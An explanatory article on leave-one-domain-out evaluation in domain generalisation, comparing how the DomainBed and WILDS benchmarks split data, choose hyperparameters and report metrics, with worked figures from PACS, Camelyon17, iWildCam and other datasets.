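# Leave-one-domain-out evaluation in domain generalisation: how DomainBed and WILDS test robustness, and where the tests fail

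## Domains, distribution shift and the reason for holding one domain out

Domain generalisation is a branch of machine learning in which a model trains on labelled data from several sources, such as hospitals, cameras or drawing styles, and must then make predictions on data from a source it has not seen. To test a method, researchers usually keep one source back, train on the others, and measure accuracy on the one they kept. DomainBed and WILDS, the field's two best-known benchmarks, both use this idea but implement it differently.

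### A classifier changes hospital

Suppose developers train a classifier to detect tumours in small images of stained tissue. They collect slides from three hospitals, set aside a random tenth, train on the rest, and find that the classifier does well on the tenth. A fourth hospital then starts using it. The laboratory there stains tissue a little darker and the scanner renders colours differently, so accuracy falls, even though the criteria for a tumour are the same.

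The cause is distribution shift, meaning that the data the model meets in use follow a different probability distribution from the data it learned from. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the two distributions are the same. The random tenth satisfied that assumption by construction, so testing on it could not reveal the shift. This case is invented, but the pattern is common enough. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021), the paper that presents DomainBed, cites several studies in which systems built on one hospital's data did not carry over to other health centres, and others in which self-driving systems performed poorly in new light or weather or with new object poses.

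A *domain* is a group of examples that share an origin, in this case a hospital. The first three hospitals are the *training domains*. The fourth would have been the *held-out domain* if the developers had obtained slides from it and reserved them for testing. *In-distribution* (ID) data are unseen examples from the training domains, such as the random tenth. *Out-of-distribution* (OOD) data come from other domains.

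The default way to train such a classifier is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). It pools the examples from all the training domains, ignores which domain each came from, and looks for the model $f$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ pooled examples:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label and $\ell$ a penalty for wrong predictions. A model can lower the average loss by using any feature that predicts the label. Suppose one of the three hospitals treats the most advanced cases, so that most tumour slides carry its slightly bluer stain. A model trained with ERM can then use the stain to predict the label. The stain is a *shortcut*, or spurious correlation, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training domains but may not do so elsewhere. ID accuracy will not reveal this, because the same hospital supplies the ID slides too.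 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention texture and object backgrounds as shortcuts that image models commonly pick up.

Researchers usually train a network on a large general dataset, typically the photo collection ImageNet, before training it on the benchmark. This first stage is called *pretraining*, and nearly every image result below depends on it.

### The formal problem

Let the training data be $M$ labelled samples, one from each of $M$ different distributions $P_1,\dots,P_M$ over pairs of input and label. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains*, state the aim as finding the function $h$ that minimises

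$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{test}}}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big]$$

where $P_{\text{test}}$ differs from every $P_i$ and the learner cannot touch any data from it during training.

As stated, this problem can't be solved, because $P_{\text{test}}$ could be a distribution in which every label means its opposite. The unseen domain has to be related to the seen ones in some way, and there are two main ways to relate them in the theory.

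Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf (2013), in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation*, assume that the inputs vary from domain to domain while the relation $P(Y\mid X)$ between input and label stays stable, or at least varies smoothly with the inputs. For example, tissue slides may be darker at one hospital than at another, but the same tissue keeps the same diagnosis. They concede that this assumption fails in many applications, and that it is unclear how to generalise in those cases.

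Training and test domains may also share a common source. *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2011) assumes that all domains, training and test alike, are independent draws from a distribution over distributions, $\mu$. The goal is then to minimise the expected loss on a new domain drawn from $\mu$. This assumption is the best justification for holding a domain out, because it makes the loss on a domain the learner has not seen a fair estimate of the loss on the next one.

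The same theory indicates how much data such an estimate needs. Scott (2019), in *Kernel Methods for Transfer Learning*, gives a compact form of the error bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap between average training loss and expected loss on a new domain is at most

$$CR\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log M+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{M}}\right)$$

where $n$ is now the number of examples per domain, $R$ limits how complex the classifier may be, and $C$ is a constant. More examples shrink the first term. Only more domains shrink the second. A benchmark with four domains and a million images in each would still be, for this purpose, a sample of four. The bound covers one family of methods and is only an upper limit, and nobody drew "photo" and "sketch" at random from a population of picture styles, so it offers no real guarantee for the image benchmarks. It does make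 plain what is scarce.

Domain generalisation and *domain adaptation* are closely related, but they differ in what data the learner may see. In unsupervised domain adaptation, the training material includes unlabelled data from the test domain. For example, the fourth hospital sends a batch of slides without diagnoses, and the developers adjust the classifier to them. In domain generalisation, the hospital sends nothing. Adaptation is easier but, as Muandet and colleagues point out, someone must repeat it for every new patient or site, which takes time that a clinic may not have.

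The line between domain generalisation and domain adaptation is less clear than these definitions suggest. The predictor that Blanchard and colleagues proposed learns no new parameters on the test domain, but it takes as input the whole unlabelled test sample as well as the example to classify. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz included a descendant of this method in DomainBed, but their version estimates the domain from single test examples.

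### From patients to picture styles

The first domains were patients. Blanchard and colleagues worked on flow cytometry, which measures physical and chemical properties of individual cells in a blood sample. Before a pathologist can use the measurements, someone has to mark the relevant type of cell by drawing boundaries on scatter plots for each patient. Blanchard and colleagues hoped to learn this task from patients whose data an expert had already marked. They trained on 10 of 35 patients and tested on the other 25, using a single split by domain without rotating the held-out patients. A classifier trained on the pooled data misclassified 2.32 per cent of the test cells, compared with 2.29 per cent for the new method.

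That difference looks negligible. Scott also reports an experiment that holds out each of the 35 patients in turn, with 5,000 cells per patient. Pooling had an error of 1.71 per cent and the new method 1.67. The gap is still tiny, but pooling did worse on 26 of the 35 patients, and a signed-rank test, which compares two methods patient by patient, gave a p-value of 0.0025. The folds share most of their training patients, so the p-value somewhat overstates the evidence. Still, 35 held-out domains are enough to test whether a small gain is consistent. Four are too few, because even a method that won on all four could not get a p-value below 0.125 on the two-sided version of the same test.

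Muandet and colleagues, who used the name "domain generalization" for the problem, also used data from patients, in this case 30 people who had received bone marrow or blood transplants. One experiment trained on 10 patients and tested on 20, and another held out each of the 30 in turn. In the second experiment, plain pooling reached 92.03 per cent accuracy with a spread of 8.21 points, while their method, combined with a classifier that accounts for differences between patients, reached 94.80 per cent with a spread of 3.81. Much of what the second experiment revealed was therefore in the spread, which a single average would have hidden.

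In computer vision, Torralba and Efros (2011) complained in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* that researchers made virtually no effort to compare an algorithm's performance across datasets. One response was to treat whole datasets as domains. VLCS combines photographs from four existing collections (PASCAL VOC 2007, LabelMe, Caltech-101 and SUN09) and keeps the five classes they share, including birds, cars and chairs. The Office benchmark started with three domains, product photos from Amazon and pictures from two kinds of camera, and a later extension added Caltech images as a fourth.

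Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, thought these benchmarks too easy. They took AlexNet, an early deep network pretrained on ImageNet, and trained it further on the pooled training domains, which is just ERM. On VLCS it averaged 72.02 per cent, against 68.60 for the best earlier method designed for domain generalisation. The comparison was partly unfair, because the older methods worked on fixed features while AlexNet could adjust all its layers. Still, the specialised methods had lost to simple pooling, and Li and colleagues blamed this partly on the data. They therefore introduced PACS, which has 9,991 images of seven classes in four styles: photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Moving from within-domain to cross-domain testing reduced accuracy by an average of 20.2 per cent in PACS and 10.0 per cent in VLCS.

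They also argued that a model that learns from photos and works on sketches would be useful, because photos are easy to collect while sketches and particular styles of art are scarce. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz are not persuaded. They remark that someone who wanted to classify cartoons would do best to collect a small labelled set of cartoons.

### Why every domain takes a turn

On PACS, a method's score depends heavily on which domain is held out. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, the pooled AlexNet scored 87.70 per cent with photos held out and 54.07 per cent with sketches held out. *Leave-one-domain-out evaluation* avoids choosing a single test domain arbitrarily. Each domain in turn becomes the test set for a model trained on the others, and the average of the scores is the headline number. In *Towards Reliable Domain Generalization*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2023) call this the usual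 protocol but argue that it is unreliable on its own.

In *NICO++*, Zhang, He and colleagues built a benchmark with more domains. They call leave-one-domain-out testing a compromise, forced on the field because PACS, VLCS and Office-Home (a dataset of everyday objects) have four domains each and DomainNet, a much larger dataset, has six. A model needs variety in its training domains to learn what stays constant between them, and holding out two of four would leave only two for training. Researchers therefore hold out one, so each trained model is tested on a single new environment, whereas a deployed model might face any number. Zhang and colleagues would rather test every trained model on several unseen domains.

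A shortage of domains seems to explain why the image benchmarks hold out one at a time. The shortage also weakens the results more than it first appears, because any two of the four PACS models share two of their three training domains, so the four scores are not independent. But scarcity cannot be the whole explanation. Muandet and colleagues had data from 30 patients, enough for a generous split, and still held patients out one at a time in a second experiment. Rotating the held-out domain uses all the data and shows which domains are hard.

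### The literature before DomainBed

Published results were still not comparable, even though researchers agreed on holding out each domain in turn. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reviewed a decade of papers and found that new algorithms appeared every year, each tested with its own mix of datasets, networks and ways of choosing the final model.

The choice of network alone could affect accuracy more than the choice of method. In the results compiled by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, the DomainBed paper, the best published average accuracy on PACS rose from 69.21 per cent in 2017 to 87.83 in 2020. Plain ERM improved almost as much, from 67.05 with the AlexNet of Li and colleagues to 85.5 in DomainBed, which used a larger pretrained network called ResNet-50, altered training images and careful tuning. Moving from ResNet-18, a smaller network of the same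 family, to ResNet-50 raised ERM's accuracy on PACS from 79.1 to 85.5. According to the first version of that paper, most earlier work on VLCS and PACS had used ResNet-18. A new method tested on a new network could therefore beat an old method tested on an old one, even if the new method itself contributed nothing.

Rotated MNIST consists of handwritten digits rotated by six angles, with each angle treated as a domain. The usual version made all six domains from the same 1,000 digits, so a model tested on digits at 75 degrees had already been trained on the same digits at the other five angles. DomainBed uses different digits for each angle.

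Tuning was harder to check because some papers didn't explain how they had chosen their hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that are fixed before training. The researchers may have used the test domain to choose them. A researcher who tries twenty settings and reports the one with the best score on sketches has used the sketches' labels, even if the model never trained on a sketch.

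### Two procedures with one name

One remedy for that last problem unfortunately has almost the same name as the test itself. *Leave-one-domain-out validation* is a way to choose hyperparameters, and it happens entirely inside the training domains. With PACS and sketches as the test domain, it runs as follows:

1. Take one setting of the hyperparameters. Train on art and cartoons and measure accuracy on photos, then train on art and photos and measure on cartoons, then train on cartoons and photos and measure on art. Average the three accuracies.
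2. Do the same for every other setting, and keep the one with the highest average.
3. Retrain with that setting on art, cartoons and photos together.

Leave-one-domain-out *evaluation* now uses the sketches for the first time, to measure the model's accuracy on them. It then repeats the whole procedure, including validation, with art, cartoons and photos each as the test domain, and averages the four results. Validation is therefore a loop inside evaluation. With 20 settings to compare, the two together take 244 training runs on PACS (60 for validation and one for retraining, for each of four test domains). An evaluation that instead picks its settings using held-out images from the training domains takes 80 runs.

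Either loop can be used without the other. *Domain Generalization via Gradient Surgery* (2021) uses the term "leave-one-domain-out strategy" for the outer loop alone. It splits every domain into 70 per cent for training, 10 for validation and 20 for testing, selects the model with the highest accuracy on the validation set, and tests it on the test images of the held-out domain. In DomainBed, all the results come from the outer loop, and the label "leave-one-domain-out cross-validation" applies only to those that also used the inner one. If a paper describes its results only as "leave-one-domain-out", readers know how the model was tested but may not know how it was chosen.

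## How DomainBed and WILDS divide their data

In DomainBed, each domain is used once as the test set. For most WILDS datasets, all researchers use the same predefined split into training and test domains. The scores from the two benchmarks therefore estimate different things.

### DomainBed, worked through on PACS

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ignore whatever training and test sets a dataset came with. They pool all its images, shuffle each domain, and cut it into a large part with 80 per cent of the images and a small part with 20 per cent. The four styles in PACS therefore make eight parts. With sketches as the test domain, the procedure is:

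1. Draw one setting of the hyperparameters at random and train a model on the large parts of art, cartoons and photos.
2. Measure its accuracy on the small parts of the same three domains.
3. Do this for 20 settings and keep the model with the highest accuracy in step 2.
4. Measure that model's accuracy on the large part of the sketches.

DomainBed then repeats these steps with art, cartoons and photos in turn as the test domain. ERM scored 84.7 per cent on art, 80.8 on cartoons, 97.2 on photos and 79.3 on sketches, which average to the published 85.5 per cent. Each score comes from a different network, trained on the other three styles, so the average measures the training method rather than any single network.

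Steps 2 and 3 are an example of *training-domain validation*, which chooses the model that does best on unseen examples from the training domains. DomainBed also includes other selection rules, such as *oracle selection*, which uses labelled data from the test domain to choose the model. The small part of the sketches is set aside for oracle selection.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz try twenty hyperparameter settings in each search, and found that trying more did not improve their results significantly. They search again for every method and every test domain, even for settings such as the learning rate that all methods share. They run the entire study three times, each with new hyperparameters, initial weights and 80/20 splits, because a method might otherwise win by luck. One method on PACS therefore takes 240 training runs, not counting any extra runs for leave-one-domain-out validation. The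 full comparison of fourteen methods on seven datasets required training 58,000 models.

DomainBed also computes its error bars from the three repetitions. For ERM on PACS, the standard error is 0.2 points. This includes random variation from the search, the initial weights and the shuffling, but not from the choice of domains, because all three repetitions use the same four styles. If those styles were drawn at random from a larger population, the spread between their scores would imply a standard error of about 4 points for the expected accuracy on a new style. That assumption is unrealistic, and a comparison of two methods on the same domains can be more precise. Even so, the ± 0.2 in 85.5 ± 0.2 greatly understates the uncertainty about accuracy on a fifth style.

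### Seven datasets, 31 domains

| Dataset | Domains | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 3 strengths of the link between colour and label | 70,000 | 2 |
| Rotated MNIST | 6 angles, from 0 to 75 degrees | 70,000 | 10 |
| PACS | art, cartoons, photos, sketches | 9,991 | 7 |
| VLCS | Caltech-101, LabelMe, SUN09, VOC 2007 | 10,729 | 5 |
| Office-Home | art, clip art, product pictures, real photos | 15,588 | 65 |
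| Terra Incognita | 4 camera-trap locations | 24,788 | 10 |
| DomainNet | clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, real photos, sketches | 586,575 | 345 |

DomainNet holds about three-quarters of the images, but the overall DomainBed average gives each dataset equal weight. Nine of the 31 domains consist of altered handwritten digits. Of the rest, only those in Terra Incognita, a dataset of wild animal photographs, are physical sites, like the hospitals in the tumour example.

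For the five datasets without digits, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz start from a pretrained ResNet-50 and vary the training images with random crops, flips, colour changes and occasional conversion to greyscale. They argue that such changes help most when they resemble the differences between domains. They leave the digit images unaltered because they know in advance which features will carry over. Adding rotated copies to the training set of Rotated MNIST, for example, would expose the model to the kind of variation that the test domain is meant to introduce.

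Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave each angle of Rotated MNIST its own digits, partly to stop test data from leaking into training and partly because 1,000 digits made an unrealistically small training set. They spread the 70,000 digits evenly, so each angle has more than 11,000. Removing the leak makes the test harder, but the extra digits make it easier, so scores on the old and new versions are not comparable.

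Later researchers have kept DomainBed's procedure but sometimes dropped its digit datasets. *Model Ratatouille* (2022), for example, reports results on the other five datasets, with each domain in turn as the test domain and 20 random hyperparameter settings per search.

### How to build a shortcut on purpose

Coloured MNIST comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), which used it to test a method for ignoring shortcuts. The recipe has three steps:

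1. Give the digits 0 to 4 one label and the digits 5 to 9 the other.
2. Flip each label with a probability of 25 per cent.
3. Colour each digit to match its label after the flip, but swap the colour with a probability that depends on the domain: 10 per cent in one, 20 per cent in another and 90 per cent in the last.

DomainBed labels these domains +90%, +80% and −90%. In the +90% domain colour agrees with the label nine times in ten, and in the −90% domain it disagrees nine times in ten. (The written description of the dataset in the DomainBed paper gives the values 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, which do not match the headings of its own results.)

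A model that reads every digit correctly and ignores colour gets only 75 per cent right because of the label noise (*Fishr*, 2021). A model that uses only colour gets 90, 80 or 10 per cent right, depending on the domain. Colour therefore predicts the label better than the digit does in two domains, but much worse in the third.

In the original experiment the −90% domain was always the test set. DomainBed tests on each of the three domains in turn, which changes the task considerably. With −90% held out, and training domains of equal size, colour agrees with the label in 85 per cent of the training examples. ERM learns to rely on colour and scores 10.0 per cent on the test domain, the same as a model that used only colour. Colour agrees with the label in 50 per cent of the training examples when +80% is held out, and in 45 per cent when +90% is held out. In both cases shape predicts the label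 better than colour does, and ERM scores 72.9 and 71.7 per cent. The three scores average 51.5 per cent, which is close to chance even though none of the three models was guessing.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in six of DomainBed's seven datasets, the domain changes how images look but probably doesn't affect which label an image should have. In the seventh, Coloured MNIST, a digit of a given shape and colour has different label probabilities in different domains. Muandet and colleagues assumed a stable relation between input and label, which holds in Coloured MNIST only if the model ignores colour.

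### One fixed division in WILDS

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) designed *WILDS* to test shifts that arise in actual use. They consider coloured digits and shifts from cartoons to photos useful for controlled studies but unlike most shifts in deployment. Their ten datasets include tissue slides, satellite images, molecules, online comments and computer code.

To be included in WILDS, a dataset had to meet three conditions. Its split had to reflect a realistic use, its training data had to come from several labelled domains to give methods something to learn from, and the shift had to cause a large drop in performance. The last condition makes sense for a benchmark, but it means that WILDS can't be used to estimate how often shifts do harm. Koh and colleagues examined several other shifts in Amazon and Yelp reviews, found only modest drops for many of them, and left them out.

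They describe training and test data as two mixtures of the same collection of domains:

$$P^{\text{train}}=\sum_{d}q_d^{\text{train}}P_d,\qquad P^{\text{test}}=\sum_{d}q_d^{\text{test}}P_d$$

Here $P_d$ is the distribution of examples in domain $d$, and $q_d$ is that domain's share of the mixture. In domain generalisation, the training and test mixtures have no domains in common. WILDS also covers *subpopulation shift*, in which every test domain appears in training but in a different proportion. Some datasets combine the two.

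A typical WILDS dataset has a training set, an OOD validation set for choosing the model, and an OOD test set, each from different domains. Most also have ID validation or test sets. Camelyon17, which contains tissue slides, and iWildCam, which contains photos from camera traps, show how this works:

| Part | Camelyon17 | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 302,436 patches from 3 hospitals | 129,809 photos from 243 cameras |
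| ID validation | 33,560 patches from the same slides | 7,314 photos from the same cameras, on other days |
| ID test | none | 8,154 photos from the same cameras, on other days |
| OOD validation | 34,904 patches from a fourth hospital | 14,961 photos from 32 other cameras |
| OOD test | 85,054 patches from a fifth hospital | 42,791 photos from another 48 cameras |

**Camelyon17** is built from slides of lymph node tissue from breast cancer patients, with ten slides from each of five Dutch hospitals. Koh and colleagues cut the slides into small square patches, and the model must predict whether the centre of a patch contains tumour. Half the patches in each split have tumour at the centre, so plain accuracy is a reasonable metric.

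ERM reached 93.2 per cent accuracy on the ID validation set, 84.9 at the fourth hospital and 70.3 at the fifth. Neither of these two hospitals was in the training data, yet their scores differ by almost 15 points. This is partly because Koh and colleagues stopped training when accuracy at the fourth hospital was highest, which favours that hospital. They had also picked the fifth hospital for the test because its patches looked the most distinctive. This makes the test deliberately hard, and ERM might well score higher at a typical new hospital.

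The ID score also requires careful interpretation because its patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, so the model has already trained on tissue from the same patients with the same stain. Koh and colleagues provide no ID test set because they could not think of a practical setting where only a random sample of a slide's patches would have labels.

The 323 cameras in iWildCam stand in several countries, and the model must choose among 182 classes, including "empty". Koh and colleagues assigned cameras to the training, validation and test sets at random, so the test cameras are not an especially hard group. When something moves, a camera takes a burst of photos, all of which stay in the same set. Splitting a burst between sets would cause the same kind of leak as reusing digits in Rotated MNIST.

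### Datasets that depart from the pattern

PovertyMap is the closest WILDS comes to rotation. The task is to estimate the wealth of villages in 23 African countries from satellite images. The dataset is small enough to be split in five different ways, called folds, each with 13 or 14 countries for training, four or five for validation and four or five for testing. Koh and colleagues average the five results. The spread between folds partly reflects how hard the chosen countries are, unlike the spread across random seeds on one fixed split.

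WILDS splits FMoW, a set of satellite images labelled with 62 types of building and land use, by time. The training images date from 2002 to 2013, the OOD validation images from 2013 to 2016 and the OOD test images from 2016 to 2018. All five world regions appear in every part, so FMoW combines domain generalisation over time with subpopulation shift over regions.

In CivilComments, the model must detect toxic online comments, and Koh and colleagues measure whether it does equally well on comments that mention each of eight identities, such as Muslim, female or Black. The training and test sets contain comments on different articles, but every identity group appears in training. A good score is therefore no evidence that a model can handle a new domain.

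### Metrics

DomainBed reports average accuracy throughout. In WILDS the metric depends on the application. For iWildCam it is macro F1. For each species, with $TP$ correct detections, $FP$ false alarms and $FN$ misses, the F1 score is

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

and macro F1 is the plain average over species. A rare species counts as much as the empty frames that make up about a third of the photos. The choice matters a great deal. Between the ID and OOD test sets, ERM's accuracy fell from 75.7 to 71.6 per cent, while its macro F1 fell from 47.0 to 31.0. Someone who looked only at accuracy would think the model had nearly solved the problem of new cameras.

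Other datasets use the worst result over a set of groups. For FMoW, this is the lowest accuracy in any region. For CivilComments, it is the lowest accuracy over 16 groups, because Koh and colleagues divide the comments about each of eight identities into toxic and non-toxic. Without this split, the model could be equally accurate on comments about two identities while flagging non-toxic comments about one and missing toxic comments about the other.

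Metrics of this kind are noisier than averages and exaggerate differences between groups, since the lowest of several noisy numbers tends to be too low. The metric for Amazon, a dataset of product reviews, is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, which was 53.8 per cent, against an average of 71.9. Koh and colleagues calculated that if all reviewers were equally easy, chance alone would put the 10th percentile at 65.4. Chance would therefore account for more than a third of the gap.

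### How much of the drop does the shift cause?

The obvious way to measure the effect of a shift is to subtract the OOD score from the ID score. Koh and colleagues call the ID score in this comparison *train-to-train*, because both the training and the test examples come from the training domains. The trouble is that the test domain may simply be harder. Write $A(S\to T)$ for the accuracy of a model trained on $S$ and tested on $T$. The simple gap then splits into two pieces:

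$$A(\text{train}\to\text{train})-A(\text{train}\to\text{test})=\underbrace{A(\text{train}\to\text{train})-A(\text{test}\to\text{test})}_{\text{difference in difficulty}}+\underbrace{A(\text{test}\to\text{test})-A(\text{train}\to\text{test})}_{\text{effect of the shift}}$$

To isolate the effect of the shift, researchers need a model trained on the test domain. They use it only to estimate what performance is achievable there.

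An application that Koh and colleagues rejected shows why this baseline is necessary. They trained models on New York police records of pedestrian stops to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of having a weapon had one. Accuracy differed greatly between racial groups and between locations. But models trained on the worst-performing groups did no better on them, so distribution shift could not explain the differences. Koh and colleagues suspect that the data for those groups were noisier, possibly because of biased policing.

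A fair *test-to-test* comparison would need as many labelled examples from the test domain as from the training domains, and no WILDS dataset has enough. Koh and colleagues therefore often use a *mixed-to-test* comparison, which adds some test-domain data to the training set and tests the model on the rest. In GlobalWheat, where the task is to find wheat heads in photos of fields, the training images come from Europe and the test images from North America and Australia. The simple gap was 25.9 points (77.1 against 51.2). A model trained with half the test images in place of an equal number of training images scored 63.3 per cent on the other half, against 49.6 for the ordinary model, a gap of 13.7 points. Nearly half of the simple gap may therefore have arisen because the test photos were harder.

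For Camelyon17, Koh and colleagues moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training set, and accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0 to 82.9 per cent. The shift between hospitals therefore accounts for much of the drop in accuracy on the fifth hospital. It probably accounts for more than those 12 points, because one slide is a small sample of a hospital. Mixed-to-test comparisons like this one, which train on data from both the training and test domains, also tend to understate the effect of a shift because one model has to fit both kinds of data.

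If many domains are divided at random, as the cameras in iWildCam are, the training and test domains should be about equally hard and the train-to-train comparison is adequate. For one dataset, OGB-MolPCBA, the ID score comes from a *random split* that shuffles all the data together. For CivilComments and Amazon, it is just the *average* over everyone, set against the worst groups or reviewers. The full results for ERM are:

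| Dataset | Domains | Metric | ID comparison | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 323 cameras | macro F1 | train-to-train | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17 | 5 hospitals | accuracy | train-to-train | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| RxRx1 (cell images) | 51 experimental batches | accuracy | mixed-to-test | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA (molecules) | 120,084 molecular scaffolds | average precision | random split | 34.4 | 27.2 |
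| GlobalWheat | 47 photo sessions | accuracy, averaged over sessions | mixed-to-test | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| CivilComments | 8 identities, toxic or not | worst-group accuracy | average | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| FMoW | 16 years, 5 regions | worst-region accuracy | mixed-to-test | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| PovertyMap | 23 countries, urban or rural | lower of urban and rural correlation | mixed-to-test | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Amazon | 2,586 reviewers | accuracy at the 10th percentile | average | 71.9 | 53.8 |
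| Py150 (code completion) | 8,421 code repositories | accuracy on method and class names | train-to-train | 75.4 | 67.9 |

The gaps in different rows are not comparable. The 36-point gap for CivilComments is the difference between an average and a minimum, while the 14-point gap for GlobalWheat is the difference between two models' scores on the same photos. The ID scores are also somewhat low, because Koh and colleagues chose the hyperparameters for OOD performance.

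### What each design can estimate

Both benchmarks include camera-trap photos. In Terra Incognita, DomainBed trains on three locations and tests on the fourth, repeating this until each location has been the test location once. In iWildCam, WILDS trains on 243 cameras and tests on 48 others, using a single split. The 48 cameras give much better evidence of how a model will perform on a new camera, even though some contribute far more photos than others. WILDS loses this advantage in Camelyon17, which has only one test hospital. Testing on each of the five hospitals in turn would have shown whether the 70 per cent accuracy was typical.

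A fixed division lets everyone test on identical data. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021), the WILDS 2.0 update, added unlabelled data to eight of the ten datasets but left the labelled splits and the metrics unchanged. Researchers were still using the splits in 2025, though the sizes they reported did not always match the originals. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports following the official splits, but lists 78,301 test patches for Camelyon17, where Koh and colleagues list 85,054.

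The error figures are also not directly comparable. DomainBed gives the standard error of a mean over three repetitions, whereas WILDS gives the standard deviation between runs, which is larger for the same runs. For Camelyon17, the standard deviation is 6.4 points over ten runs, equivalent to a standard error of about 2 points.

| | DomainBed | WILDS |
|---|---|---|
| Test domains | each domain in turn | one fixed set, except for PovertyMap's five folds |
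| Division of examples | new random split in each repetition | the same for every researcher |
| Hyperparameters | a new search for each method and test domain | mostly tuned for ERM and reused for other methods |
| Main score | accuracy, averaged over held-out domains | a metric suited to each application |
| Can estimate | how well a training method does on average when one of a few known domains is missing, and which domains are hard | performance under one specified shift and, where a suitable ID comparison exists, how much the shift costs |
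| Cannot estimate | accuracy on a new kind of domain with any precision, or how much of a low score is due to the shift | whether other test domains would give the same result, or how often shifts do harm in general |

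## Choosing a model without seeing the test domain

Each score in DomainBed or WILDS belongs to a model that researchers picked from many candidates. A search over 20 hyperparameter settings produces 20 networks, each with many *checkpoints*, or copies saved at different stages of training. In ordinary machine learning, researchers pick the candidate that does best on validation examples, which are labelled examples kept out of training. This works because the validation examples come from the same distribution as the test examples. In domain generalisation, researchers aren't supposed to have labelled data from the test domain, so the validation examples must come from somewhere else.

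The choice of hyperparameters matters a good deal. In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) tested 64 hyperparameter settings on each held-out domain of VLCS and Office-Home. The best setting beat the median by 2.8 to 9.5 points, depending on the domain.

No selection rule can be right for every possible test domain, as Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*. Suppose checkpoints A and B give different answers for some image. One test domain could consist of that image alone, with A's answer as the true label, and another of the same image with B's answer as the true label. The training domains are identical in both cases, so a rule that uses only them cannot choose correctly in both. Such test domains are unrealistic, but they show that every rule needs an assumption about how the test domain relates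 to the training domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore regard a domain generalisation method as incomplete until its inventors specify how to choose its hyperparameters.

### Three rules and their assumptions

DomainBed includes three rules, each of which scores every hyperparameter setting $\lambda$ and selects the one with the highest score. Let $1,\dots,M$ be the training domains and $t$ the test domain, and let $B_d$ and $S_d$ be the large and small parts of domain $d$. As before, $A(\cdot\to\cdot)$ is the accuracy of a model trained on one set and tested on another, and the subscript $\lambda$ now marks the hyperparameter setting.

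*Training-domain validation* uses the score

$$A_\lambda(B_1\cup\dots\cup B_M\;\to\;S_1\cup\dots\cup S_M)$$

Training-domain validation assumes that test examples follow roughly the same distribution as training examples. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz cite a theoretical bound on test-domain error, equal to the error on the training domains plus a term for the distance between the training and test domains. If that distance is large, a good validation score guarantees little about test error. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) attributes many poor model choices to shortcuts, since validation images from the training domains contain them too.

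*Leave-one-domain-out validation* trains $M$ models for each setting and averages their accuracies:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{d=1}^{M}A_\lambda\Big(\bigcup_{e\neq d}B_e\;\to\;B_d\Big)$$

After selecting the best hyperparameters, leave-one-domain-out cross-validation retrains the model on all $M$ training domains. It assumes, as Blanchard and colleagues did, that training and test domains are drawn from a single distribution over domains. Several domains could be left out at a time, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that this would require many more experiments and add another hyperparameter, the number of domains to leave out.

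*Oracle selection* uses the score

$$A_\lambda(B_1\cup\dots\cup B_M\;\to\;S_t)$$

Choosing a model using labelled data from the test domain requires no assumption about how the domains are related. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept this as a valid way to benchmark a method, because it uses test-domain labels. When they do use it, they evaluate each hyperparameter setting on the test domain only once, at the last checkpoint. The result can be too high because the selection uses test labels, or too low because the limit leaves fewer candidates to choose from. They also tried limiting the number of test-domain images instead, but the results varied too much.

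### The effect on ERM

| Dataset | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out validation | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 51.5 | 36.7 | 57.8 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 97.7 | 97.8 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 77.2 | 77.6 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 83.0 | 86.7 |
| Office-Home | 66.5 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 | 41.4 | 53.0 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Average | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 |

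On average, ERM scores 2.1 points higher with oracle selection than with training-domain validation. (The text of the DomainBed paper gives 2.3, which does not match its table.) Coloured MNIST and Terra Incognita account for about nine tenths of the 2.1-point gain. On the other five datasets, the average gain is only 0.3 points. The gain on Coloured MNIST comes entirely from the −90% domain, where accuracy rises from 10.0 to 28.7 per cent. On Terra Incognita, accuracy rises by 3 to 10 points at all four camera locations.

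Leave-one-domain-out validation does worse than training-domain validation on all seven datasets, and its average accuracy is 3.4 points lower. Coloured MNIST accounts for more than 60 per cent of that deficit. Without it, the averages are 69.1 per cent for training-domain validation, 67.6 per cent for leave-one-domain-out validation and 70.5 per cent for test-domain validation.

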